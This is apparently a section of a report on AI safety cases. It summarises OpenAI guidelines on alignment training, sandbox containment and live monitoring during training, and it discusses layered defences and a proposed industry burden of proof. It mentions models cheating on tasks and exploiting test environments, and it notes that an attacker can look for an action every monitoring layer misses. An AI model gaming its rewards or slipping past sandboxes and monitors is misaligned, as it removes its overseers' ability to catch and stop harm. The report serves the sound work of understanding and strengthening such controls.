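### Safety cases

Some developers now want to combine tests with other evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries.

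OpenAI published guidelines for such cases on September 29, 2026. They apply before and during the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models, but not to deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their three parts:

- Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for cheating on their tasks and should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
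- Containment should keep models inside sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. Developers should keep attacking these themselves to find gaps.
- Monitoring should detect harmful actions as they happen, alert a person and pause the run.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and each should be able to veto the run. If nobody confirms a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

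Only the first of the three parts is a soft method as this report uses the term. Containment removes actions, as a shield does, but it lacks the proof that a shield provides. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is more explicit about the soft part. It says of the research phase that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so the company relies heavily on sandboxes and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also uses several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. If three layers each missed 5% of harmful actions independently, together they would miss only 1 in 8,000. But an attacker looks for an action that all three miss, so the failure rates can't simply be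 multiplied.

OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, while alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains broader access. This shift is hard to avoid because an assistant in a sealed sandbox can't do much useful work. It also means OpenAI relies more on soft training after public release, when outside attackers can choose the prompts.

OpenAI has since proposed that other companies accept a similar burden of proof. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that companies would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
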